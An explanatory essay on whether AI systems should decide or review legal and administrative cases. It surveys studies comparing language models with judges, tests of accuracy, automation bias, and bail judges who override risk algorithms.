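The judge has no reason to prefer either of the first two rulings, so Cox thinks the judge can rationally choose between them by tossing a coin. But she can't rationally admit this in her judgment, because under both theories the case has an obvious answer, so a ruling that relied on a coin would be unacceptable. She therefore tosses the coin, upholds the refusal and gives reasons based on consistency, which may be good reasons but don't describe how she decided.

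Cox argues that the problem with tossing a coin also arises with more ordinary tie-breakers, such as asking which party would suffer less from losing. It also arises when a judge finds one theory more plausible than the other and weighs how serious each possible mistake would be.

The example depends on both theories treating the case as easy. If they allowed that it was close, the judge could say so, as British judges often do, though she would still have to conceal the coin. Cox accepts that judges sometimes disclose their doubts, but thinks they lose something by it. The example also does not answer Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection, because the judge meets his low standard by considering both principles before tossing the coin. But it weakens the claim that people should prefer human judges because those judges give their real reasons.

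### Fixing the answer in advance

Normative uncertainty is also a problem for the better-decision argument, which assumes that people know which decision is better. Developers usually settle this beforehand by writing rules or training a system towards a chosen goal. Cox imagines a rule-based "Chief Justice Robot" and argues that its developers would be irrational to build in only the theory they found most plausible.

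Suppose they are 90% confident that consistency should win in cases like Ruth's. A machine built on that view would uphold the refusal every time. But if the developers are right, paying Ruth would be only a minor departure from policy, whereas if they are wrong, refusing her would be a grave injustice. Let the minor mistake count as 1 and the grave one as 20. The expected cost of each ruling is the probability that it is mistaken multiplied by the seriousness of the mistake:

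Pay Ruth: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Refuse her: 0.1 × 20 = 2

The machine should therefore pay her, even though its developers think payment is probably a mistake. It should do so whenever the grave mistake is more than nine times as serious as the minor one.

Building only one theory into the machine can also go wrong when that theory permits more than one outcome. Suppose the developers slightly favour a theory that allows the council either to pay Ruth or to refuse her, while the rival theory requires it to pay. Paying her would be acceptable under both theories, but a machine that applied only the favoured one might still refuse.

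The weights of 1 and 20 are invented, and choosing real ones would be difficult for human judges too. As Cox acknowledges, two theories may measure seriousness on different scales, or one may not measure it at all.

The criticism applies less clearly to a language model than to a rule-based machine. Developers do not have to build a single theory of judging into a language model, and an operator can ask it to consider both principles and the seriousness of each mistake. Cox notes that computer scientists are working on systems that treat their own objectives as uncertain, and suggests that machines might help judges with normative questions. The criticism therefore rules out one way of building an AI reviewer, but not every way. Still, training may make a model more likely to favour councils over claimants, and every claimant would face that bias until somebody changed the model.

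Cox thinks people should ask how much to decide at once, rather than whether humans or machines decide better. They could resolve uncertainty for a whole class of cases, for each case, or for each issue within a case. There is no time to deliberate before a self-driving car crashes, so its makers probably have to choose a general rule in advance. Courts may exist partly to consider hard cases one at a time.

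How much a judge decides at once can change the result. Suppose Ruth wins only if the adviser's words amounted to a clear promise and the council had no good enough reason to break it. Her judge is torn equally between three legal approaches:

| Approach | Was there a clear promise? | Did the council lack a good reason to break it? | Does Ruth win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
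| C | No | Yes | No |

On each issue, two of the three approaches favour Ruth, so she would win if the judge settled the issues one by one. But she loses overall under two of the three, so she would lose if the judge considered only the outcome. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in courts with several judges, and Cox suggests that it could also arise in a single judge's reasoning. Cox does not claim to know in general how much judges should decide at once. The developers of an AI reviewer might make that choice for thousands of cases without noticing.

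### Human reversal without human superiority

The arguments about legitimacy give another reason to reject the dilemma's second premise, that humans must be better at deciding than an AI reviewer if they may overturn it. Perhaps Ruth is owed a judge who can weigh reasons as she can, or at least someone who must answer to her for the result. Either obligation would justify letting a human overturn the AI, whether or not the human is right more often. Similarly, a patient may refuse an operation that her surgeon rightly recommends, even though she knows less about surgery.

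Ebrahimi Afrouzi would not accept an AI reviewer even if people could appeal to a human judge. He argues that if a judge sincerely reconsidered every AI ruling, the AI's work would be redundant. He also argues that the state could not limit reconsideration to appealed rulings, because every loser could complain that the AI had no proper reasons. He worries, too, that tired judges would simply approve what the AI had written. He agrees with the dilemma's conclusion that an AI should not replace the courts, but he doesn't need to show that humans are more accurate. His point about redundancy seems too strong, though, because many people who could appeal never do, and those who accepted the AI's ruling might get an answer sooner.

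If the AI becomes accurate enough, letting humans reverse its decisions for the sake of legitimacy means accepting more mistakes. In the earlier example of an AI reviewer that made only ten mistakes in 1,000 cases, human appeals would add about six. If councils could appeal too, some of these mistakes would take money from people whose claims the AI had correctly allowed, and a claimant who needed the money for rent might not care that a human had made the mistake.

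This drawback is clearest in factual disputes, where a judge who wrongly overturns the AI leaves someone with the wrong result. In Ruth's case, lawyers could reasonably defend either result, so it would be hard to show that a human reversal had made the decision less accurate. Human judges therefore have the strongest claim to the final say in conflicts of principle, which is roughly where Huq made his exception. But somebody would have to identify those conflicts, and if the AI reviewer did so, it would control how often a human became involved.

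Ruth could give up her right to a human judge for a quicker or more reliable answer if that right exists for her benefit, but her consent would not be enough if it exists to keep state power in the hands of people who must answer for it. Coglianese thinks many people would prefer automation to waiting years for a human decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that courts are slow because governments underfund them, so nobody should have to choose between a backlog and an AI judge. He is right that governments could pay for more judges, but until they do, some claimants would be better off with the choice.

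## Tests that compare AI systems with judges

It is hard to compare judges with AI systems by giving both the same cases and marking their answers, because disputed legal questions often have no agreed answer and judges seldom volunteer. *The Judge Variable* (2025) calls recruiting judges impractical because they tend to take offence at the suggestion that their rulings are inconsistent. Its researchers instead trained models on the past decisions of particular judges and compared how the models handled the same case.

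### Where people agree on the answer

In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, the law professor Michael Hasday (2025) looks for ways to show that a machine judges more accurately than a person. He begins with baseball, where human umpires wrongly call about 8% of balls and strikes. A radar system that tracks each pitch through a computer-generated strike zone does much better. Even the system's opponents accept this, and Major League Baseball has used it to grade umpires.

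This agreement did not come from a clear rule. Under the written rule, a pitch that only clips the edge of the three-dimensional strike zone is arguably a strike, but umpires usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect. Somebody had to choose a zone before anyone could count the machine's errors, just as somebody had to define "social support" before anyone could mark MM's score.

Minor-league baseball has also tried a system in which the umpire decides first and a machine makes the final decision if a team challenges the call. The team loses the challenge if the machine confirms the call. Hasday imagines a similar arrangement for courts, in which people who appealed to a robot judge and lost would pay the other side's legal fees. That would discourage weak appeals, but also strong ones by people who could not afford the risk.

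Of all legal decisions, bail decisions are the most like those in baseball, because a released defendant's later behaviour can be measured. Hasday cites an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that an algorithm could cut crime by 14% to 25% while jailing as many people as judges do, or jail 19% to 42% fewer people with no increase in crime.

Such figures show greater accuracy only if people agree on what bail hearings are for and how to measure success, and the algorithm does better on that measure. Critics dispute all three points. Some think bail decisions should also reduce racial disparities. Others point out that a defendant who misses a hearing may be looking after a child rather than fleeing, and that arrests partly reflect where the police patrol. There is also evidence that COMPAS, a widely used risk assessment program, predicts reoffending no better than people with little or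 no expertise in criminal justice.

Few areas of law could meet all three conditions. Sentencing has several competing aims. Contract law has a widely accepted aim, to establish what the parties intended, but no way to measure whether a court has achieved it. Judicial review seems to have the same problem. Most people would agree that it should keep public authorities within the law, but nothing that happens after a judgment shows whether the authority had in fact acted lawfully.

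### Agreement with a higher court

Hasday proposes scoring human and robot judges by how often a higher court agrees with them. Legal systems already treat the higher court's answer as the correct one. He would also count how often the losing party appeals, since people are more likely to pay for an appeal against a bad decision. Cases would have to be randomly assigned to humans and robots, and both would have to decide from documents. A trial judge who has watched a witness give evidence knows things that an appeal court reading the transcript does not, so the appeal court can't fairly assess her decision.

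Hasday illustrates the test with American immigration cases. About 650 immigration judges hear them, and roughly a fifth of their decisions go to the Board of Immigration Appeals, whose 23 members usually decide alone, from the written record. The losing party takes about a quarter of the Board's decisions to a federal court of appeals. Hasday suggests promoting some members to a new court just above the Board and filling their places with robot judges. The new court would review a random sample of decisions by the robots and the remaining human members, because reviewing only the decisions people chose to appeal would distort the comparison. If the robots did better, the government could add more, but it should keep some human members so that the comparison could continue.

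AI systems might well outperform the Board's judges in a test. The Board receives nearly 30,000 appeals a year, about 1,300 for each member, or five every working day. In 2005 one federal court of appeals complained that it had reversed the Board, wholly or partly, in 40% of cases over the past year. But if AI systems did better than such overworked judges, that might show only that the Board needs more judges.

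Agreement with a higher court is also slightly different from accuracy. Suppose the higher court is right in 90% of the sampled cases, and each case has two possible answers. A robot that was always right would agree with the court 90% of the time. A robot that imitated the court, including its mistakes, could agree with it every time and score higher while making more errors.

Judicial review, which relies mostly on documents, would suit Hasday's test better than a benefit appeal like MM's, which involves live evidence. However, the test cannot score an AI that replaced the highest court, because there would be no higher court to mark its decisions.

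### Persuading expert readers

In "Chief Justice Robots" (2019), Eugene Volokh proposes that a panel of experts, such as retired judges, read opinions written by humans and by an AI. If the panel found the AI's opinions more persuasive, he argues, the AI should get the job. As Hasday explains, Volokh doesn't test for accuracy because he thinks the law is too indeterminate for anyone to establish which decisions are correct.

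Hasday objects that an opinion can be persuasive and wrong. He imagines a father who pushes a stroller through a park where vehicles are forbidden, and a reader who is sure the father has done nothing wrong. After reading a brilliant opinion for fining him, she thinks the case is fairly close, but still thinks he should not pay. A one-line opinion in the father's favour would not have changed her view at all, even though she agrees with it.

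This example is weaker than it looks, because Volokh asks whether an opinion persuaded the reader that its result was legally correct, and the brilliant opinion did not. A more serious problem is that a language model can often write a convincing opinion for either side. The panel could test for this by reading two opinions from the same system in the same case, one for each party. If each opinion convinced the experts who read it, the test would be measuring advocacy. The experts would also need the case file, because a well-written refusal of MM's claim might have left out what his partner said. Hasday doubts that people would agree on who the experts are.

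Expert panels are expensive, so researchers often use language models to mark answers instead. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for writing appeal judgments, had four legal experts check a model's marking of 50 cases. When the model and the experts sorted answers into categories, their agreement was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper calls this substantial, though statisticians more often call it moderate. The correlation between the model's rankings and the experts' was fairly high for the verdicts (0.77) but lower for the facts (0.45).

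*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used cases from the European Court of Human Rights and had three people and three models mark the reasoning. All six put the three versions of the test in the same order. But on the finer ranking, even GPT-5.5, the model closest to the people, had a correlation with them of only 0.33. The models agreed more with each other than with the people, so their agreement did not show that their marks were right.

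### Agreement with the average judge

Hasday thinks the easiest way to defend a robot judge may be to have it predict how every qualified human judge would rule and then adopt the majority's answer. He relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, which applies to questions with two possible answers. If the members of a group decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member. For example, if three judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time.

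The theorem also implies that a majority is less accurate than a single judge when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If some feature of a case misleads judges so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time. Copying the majority therefore removes one judge's slips but can make a mistake that most judges share more common.

The robot's developers would also have to decide how to count the votes, because the same predictions about the same judges can support opposite rulings. In Hasday's example, judges A and B each have a two-thirds chance of granting a request, and judge C is certain to refuse it. If the robot counts each judge's more likely vote, the request succeeds by two to one. But if the robot rules according to the chance of success before one of the three judges picked at random, which is four ninths, it would refuse the request.

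The judges' average can also stand in for the correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) tested models on criminal sentencing, where, its researchers acknowledge, nobody knows the correct sentence. They found that every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. They argue that this brings the models closer to any plausible correct answer.

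A model can be closer than a typical judge to the judges' average sentence and still be further from the right one. Suppose three judges would impose two, four and nine years. Their average is five, and they differ from it by about 2.7 years on average. A model that imposes seven years differs from it by only two. But if the right sentence is three years, the judges are wrong by about 2.7 years on average and the model is wrong by four. A model that always imposed exactly the average would be at least as close to the right sentence as a typical judge, but a model that only comes near the average may not be, particularly if it always errs in the same direction. The study is better evidence that models could reduce differences between judges than that they sentence more accurately.

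### A war crimes appeal and a car accident

Consistency can be checked without knowing the correct answer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used a similar method to compare a language model with judges. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* ("AI as judge") reports that the model received the facts, the relevant law and summaries of earlier decisions, then had to uphold or reverse the lower court's ruling.

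The appeal had four versions, in which the defendant seemed either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's ruling either agreed or conflicted with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran rewrote their instructions to try to make the model behave more like a judge, but this did not work.

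Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions, so two or three different votes could have changed the result. Posner himself later described the effect of sympathy on the judges as marginal, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on his April 2026 lecture.

In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran tested newer models on a more ordinary problem, borrowed from Spamann and Klerman's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2023). A car accident happens in one state, both parties live in another, and the court must choose which state's law to apply. A French press account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* ("OpenAI's GPT-5 outperforms federal judges in a legal reasoning experiment"), describes the design. Some of the 61 federal judges sat in an imaginary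 Wyoming court, where a firm rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers took that to mean the parties' home state. They also varied where the accident happened and which party seemed sympathetic, which made eight versions.

Computertrends gives the share of decisions that followed the law, as the researchers understood it:

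| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 92% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 50% |

Someone could score near 50% without guessing by always applying the law of the place of the accident, which would be right in every Wyoming version and wrong in every South Dakota one. Spamann and Klerman found that judges who were supposed to apply the looser standard tended to follow this rule instead. Habit may therefore explain part of the judges' low score, but not all of it, because judges also made mistakes in two of the four Wyoming versions.

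The South Dakota results are harder to interpret, because a judge could reasonably think that the place of the accident had the most significant relationship to the dispute. Posner and Saran accept that such a standard leaves judges some discretion. But GPT-5 also had a statistically significant lead in Wyoming, so its advantage does not depend entirely on how the researchers read the standard.

### Whether stricter judging is better judging

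A court that follows precedent closely treats people alike, whether or not it likes them. This matters most to people who are easy to dislike, such as a man accused of war crimes or a claimant who is rude to everyone at the hearing. Following precedent also lets people plan. The DWP could recheck old awards after MM's case because it could expect tribunals to follow the ruling.

Posner and Saran nevertheless suggest that the judges' apparent weakness may be a strength, because human judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. In his lecture, Posner pointed out that students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want students as judges. He thinks AI systems learn what he calls the official story of law. Published opinions present judges' decisions as the product of rules and seldom mention other influences, so a model trained on them learns the rules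 but not the other influences.

The experiments give this defence of judges little support. In the war crimes appeal, the defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question. In the car accident case, the judges did not favour the more sympathetic party, although Spamann and Klerman found some bias towards plaintiffs in general. Judges given a flexible standard also tended to fall back on the rigid rule, the opposite of what one would expect from wise discretion. The University of Chicago Law School reports that some judges simply made factual or legal errors.

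Even so, GPT-5's perfect score does not show that it would make an exception when the law called for one, because a system that never made exceptions could have earned the same score. A fairer test would include both cases where a strict reading of the rule is right and cases where it is plainly unjust and the law allows another result. Researchers could then compare how well judges and models tell the two kinds apart.

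Indifference to sympathy may not be a fixed property of language models either. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models play jurors with assigned profiles in controversial criminal cases. The models' decisions followed the profile's ideology or its affinity with the defendant, their early impressions tended to persist, and an emotional statement by the defendant could help or harm him. The simulated jurors did not deliberate together, and playing a juror differs from writing a judgment. But the study suggests that the operator's instructions could affect an AI reviewer's impartiality, so a good result would apply only to the model and instructions tested.

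None of these experiments tested judicial review. The court in the war crimes appeal was reviewing another court's decision, and the car accident case was a private dispute. The European Court of Human Rights does decide whether states have broken the law, but the study that used its cases examined how well the models reasoned.

Strictness would have mixed effects in judicial review. A strict reviewer would be less likely to cancel a lawful decision merely because it was harsh. But public law forbids officials from applying their own policies too rigidly, so the reviewer would have to recognise such rigidity as a legal error.

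Researchers could build a test of this fairly easily. They could take a lawful benefit decision and plant an error in the file, such as the official refusing PIP because the claimant had savings. They could also write a version in which the official made no legal error but reached a result that most people would find too severe. A good reviewer should cancel the decision with the planted error and leave the severe one alone. Because the researchers planted the errors, they would know the correct answers, at least for errors that are plain once noticed.

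### Disputed cases and new law

The car accident experiment is good evidence that leading models can apply a rule at least as reliably as federal judges when the law is clear and the facts are settled. Expecting the same in cases where lawyers disagree would be a mistake, because a high score in those cases may show only that a model gives the majority's answer.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) shows how this can happen, although it concerns examiners, not judges. Three examiners trained by Thailand's Bar Council marked the same 15 exam essays using the official marking rules and a model answer. On the contested essays, two of them read the rules one way and the third read them another way. Agreement among the examiners was 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 among three leading language models that marked the same essays. Of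 the 26 models in the study, 22 marked the contested essays in or near the range the two examiners used, and none consistently reproduced the third examiner's marks.

The models' agreement therefore hid a real dispute. If a court system chose its AI reviewer by testing which model agreed most often with human judges, it would also tend to select for the majority's reading. That may be acceptable when the majority is right, but a claimant whose best argument rests on a minority view would face a reviewer that seldom accepted it. The reviewer's consistent record would not show that the question was open.

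Cases that call for a change in the law are even harder to score. Hasday's test would exclude any case in which the higher court openly overruled a precedent, because the lower court had been right to follow it. This is fair to the judges being compared, but it removes the cases that would best show whether an AI can tell when a precedent should be overruled. GPT-4o followed precedent closely in the war crimes appeal, which is a poor sign for using AI as a final court, though newer models might behave differently.

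Chief Justice John Roberts has argued that AI can inform decisions about how the law should develop but cannot make them, because it relies largely on existing information. Hasday replies that lawyers usually already understand the possible directions well, and that a machine might be as likely as a judge to find one they had missed. He cites Adam Unikowsky, who asked Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, to propose legal standards for recent US Supreme Court cases. Unikowsky found that it could produce standards neither party had suggested, and at least once he thought its standard was clearer and easier to apply than any from the parties or the court. This is one reader's opinion of an old model, but it counts against the idea that such systems can only repeat what lawyers have already proposed. It does not show that a model could correctly decide when to adopt a new standard.

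Posner would have humans decide close cases regardless of test results. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he wants a person to make what is effectively a coin toss, so that others can dispute the result. When either answer is defensible, measuring accuracy cannot settle whether a person or an AI should choose.

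## Experiments with people who review or receive machine decisions

Letting judges overturn an AI reviewer is useful only if they do so in the right cases. The judge in the earlier example was right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI had made a mistake. A real judge might overlook mistakes in a confidently worded ruling, or distrust the AI and reverse it when it was right. Researchers have studied both problems, but mostly with officials, bail judges and members of the public rather than judges hearing appeals from an AI.

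### Accepting a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) traces the research back to aircraft crews. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not warn them, and a commission error when they follow its wrong advice. If an AI reviewer's ruling left out what MM's partner had said, and the appeal judge overlooked it too, she would make an omission error. If she adopted the ruling's misreading of "social support", she would make a commission error.

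Researchers can measure the bias by giving people some wrong advice from a machine and comparing their mistakes with those of people who had no advice. They can also give everyone the same advice and vary only where people think it came from. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc used the second method in three Dutch experiments with 2,854 participants in total. The participants acted as school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. They read a written assessment of each teacher and a number predicting the teacher's performance. Some thought an algorithm had produced the number, and others thought a person had.

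Participants were no more likely to follow the number when they thought it came from an algorithm. The civil servants in the third experiment were less likely to follow it, which the researchers attribute to a recent scandal over an algorithm used by the Dutch tax authorities. These results were somewhat unexpected, because a 2012 review of 74 papers had found automation bias in many fields. But the method cannot detect people who trust a bad number equally regardless of its source. Kazim and Tomlinson also think the bias may appear once officials are used to working with AI and have lost their initial doubts. Judges who worked with a good AI reviewer every day would probably reach that point.

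In the second Dutch experiment, participants were more likely to act on the lowest number when the teacher who received it had a Moroccan name instead of a Dutch one. Judges who reversed an AI reviewer fairly often might therefore still let its mistakes stand when the mistakes matched a stereotype.

People rely on a machine more when they have several things to do at once or when its output is hard to verify, and may do so even if they do not trust it much. Trust also changes with experience. In one experiment, people trusted an automated aid at first but came to distrust it after seeing it make errors, even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err made people rely on it more, sometimes when they should not have.

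### Laws that depend on a human check

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials remain free to depart from the software, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. Police in London, for example, thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they actually were. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

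Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green argues that this makes the staff's job harder, since judging a prediction is harder than making one. His argument resembles the dilemma's claim that only a better decision-maker can check an AI. It is convincing for a risk score, because a score of four out of six gives no visible sign of error, but less so for a written ruling on a benefit claim, which a judge can compare with the medical report.

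Green also thinks the promise of human oversight makes bad systems easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, the risk assessment program, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that such a tool is useful only if it changes some sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so.

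Human oversight can also shift the blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigators, although his department had chosen to use the system. A judge who approved an AI reviewer's mistake could likewise be blamed for a system a ministry had bought.

Green would replace this reliance on individuals with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suited the decision and show by experiment that people could oversee it. The agency would test this oversight first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology. The agency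 would then keep monitoring how officials used the algorithm.

He would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion wholly or mainly to people. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would let the algorithm handle most of it, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. Ruth's claim would probably stay with a human judge because it involves a conflict between a promise and a policy, but a dispute over whether someone had filed a form on time might go mostly to the algorithm.

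Green is also sceptical of a right to human review after an automated decision, because many people will not know how to use it and the reviewer may override the algorithm badly. The first objection applies to any appeal. The evidence for the second comes mostly from studies of people who used an algorithm in every case they handled, whereas a judge would hear only the appealed cases. As calculated earlier, such a judge can reduce errors even if she is less accurate than the algorithm overall.

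### Bail judges who override an algorithm

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from a large city on the US east coast, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm scores each defendant from one to six on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, then recommends release or detention. The law allows judges to consider only these two risks, but they still often override the recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured whether these overrides were right.

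A lenient judge releases more people, so more of them will miss court or be arrested again, even if she predicts well who will. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 126 of them (18%) miss court or are arrested again. The researchers would compare that group with the 700 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If only 105 of those (15%) would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's disagreements with the algorithm made her decisions worse.

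Some of those 700 defendants were in jail, though, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so other judges had released similar people. The researchers used those people's behaviour to estimate the missing results.

They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by tossing a coin. The other 10% beat the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, gives the sample as 62 judges, so that 10% was only about six people. The review therefore treats the evidence about them as suggestive.

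The better judges had about as much experience as the others and similar political affiliations, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They differed in their use of information that the algorithm did not have.

A pretrial officer could add a warning to the file, for instance that the defendant seemed to threaten the community. The weaker judges gave these warnings too little weight and gave too much to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted when another judge's defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, detaining more low-risk people with no detectable gain in accuracy. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to race and other demographic factors, while the better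 judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, so having it was not enough. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule on overrides suits every judge, and suggest training the weaker judges or limiting their freedom to override the algorithm. This would be hard to do in judicial review, where later events seldom reveal which judges were wrong. A government that used its own statistics to limit some judges' power to rule against it would also threaten their independence.

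Overrides have had mixed effects elsewhere. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened racial disparities. In Virginia, following a risk tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges regularly departed from it and avoided some of that harm.

A judge who relies on the same few facts as the software is unlikely to add much. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes earlier research in which a simple decision tree using a handful of facts accurately reproduced British bail decisions. It also gives two reasons to let people override the software: the data may contain errors, and the case may have unusual facts. A person is most likely to have information that the software lacks in those cases.

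### A trial in which the judge did better

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) reached a result more favourable to human judgment. They ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release arrested people on a signed promise or require cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge also saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores people on age and criminal history and leads to a recommendation.

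The trial had the same gap in its data, since nobody knows how a person who had to post bail would have behaved without it. Suppose 1,000 people are randomly assigned to each group. The number who would stay out of trouble if released without bail is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups. If the judge releases 620 people who stay out of trouble when she sees the PSA and 600 when she does not, she has required bail unnecessarily from about 20 fewer people with the PSA. The researchers can also count the people in each group who were released and then got into trouble. Together, these two comparisons show whether the advice reduced errors.

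The judge departed from the PSA in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the PSA raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The study also estimated a range for how the PSA would have done alone, and found that it would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring bail from people who did not need it. A large language model would also have done worse than the judge.

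This result does not necessarily contradict the study of the 62 judges, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues moved the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked people by risk. The Wisconsin researchers tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood. The PSA may have ranked people well but used too strict a cutoff. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the Wisconsin trial, suggested that the recommendations were harsher than necessary. The two places also used different tools, and the Wisconsin results come from interim data.

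Like the Wisconsin judge, a judge who reviews an AI's rulings sees decisions with the cutoff already built in. She may be able to correct a system that is consistently too strict, even if it ranks cases better than she could, but only if she knows it is too strict. She is unlikely to learn that by reviewing one case at a time.

*Triage Score* (2026) extends this work with a new randomised trial of the PSA in Utah. Its researchers have all the information the judges had, including police affidavits, and use generative AI to account for the affidavits' contents. This should make it easier to tell whether a judge who rejects the score has noticed something in the case documents or is guessing.

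Advice can change judges' decisions even when it contains no new information. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges in Kentucky changed their bail decisions when they received recommendations alongside the same risk predictions as before. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright estimates that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. She thinks the recommendations may have changed the consequences for judges of making certain decisions. A judge who releases someone dangerous is presumably easier to defend if the official advice was to release that person.

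An AI reviewer's ruling could have the same effect. If the judge wrongly upholds it, she has made the same mistake as an expensive and well-tested system, but if she wrongly reverses it, the mistake is hers alone. She might therefore uphold a ruling she doubts, even if she doesn't overestimate the AI.

### Reading an AI's reasons

Unlike bail algorithms, which produce scores, an AI reviewer would produce pages of reasons. Those reasons could make it harder for a judge to find mistakes. In experiments that Green collects, explanations led people to trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. In one experiment, this happened even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Other researchers found that people were worse at noticing a model's errors when they could see how it worked.

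Those experiments predate current language models, which write far more persuasively, and they did not test judges reviewing legal rulings. Judges have some advantages over the participants, because they are used to hearing good arguments for the losing side and can check a ruling against its sources.

In an ordinary appeal, however, someone who can argue well usually replies to the ruling before the judge decides. A claimant without a lawyer who appeals an AI reviewer's ruling may answer ten polished pages with two paragraphs. The judge can check the ruling's claims about the evidence, but she will find it much harder to notice omissions, particularly if she reads the ruling first and bases her sense of which questions are important on it.

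### How the public rates an AI judge

People who lose may still be dissatisfied with a check that works well. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2021) tested whether Americans think a human judge is fairer than an AI one. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 people a short story in which a man called John sought a refund for a damaged camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version.

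The stories also varied at random in other ways. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not, and when the algorithm decided, the hearing consisted of him speaking to a computer that transcribed what he said. The decision was either too complex to describe simply or "interpretable", meaning that anyone could follow it through a flowchart and see how much each factor had mattered. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from one to seven.

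They rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human on average. Surprisingly, the gap did not differ significantly between the camera, the bail decision and the prison sentence, even though ten years in prison were at stake in the last. A hearing and an interpretable decision each raised the ratings by about 0.3 points.

The researchers repeated the bail story in March 2021 with 5,086 people. The gap in perceived fairness between the human and the algorithm was 0.58 points, and a hearing and an interpretable decision again added about 0.3 points each. People therefore rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting" and suggest that courts could make up for the lack of a human judge by giving people more procedure.

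But the human judge still got higher ratings than the algorithm when both offered the same procedure. A hearing raised the human judge's average rating from about 4.6 to 4.9 and the algorithm's from about 4.1 to 4.3. Offsetting therefore makes most sense where people now get a hurried decision on paper, as they do in many American immigration appeals. It would help less in a case like MM's, because he already had a hearing before a human judge.

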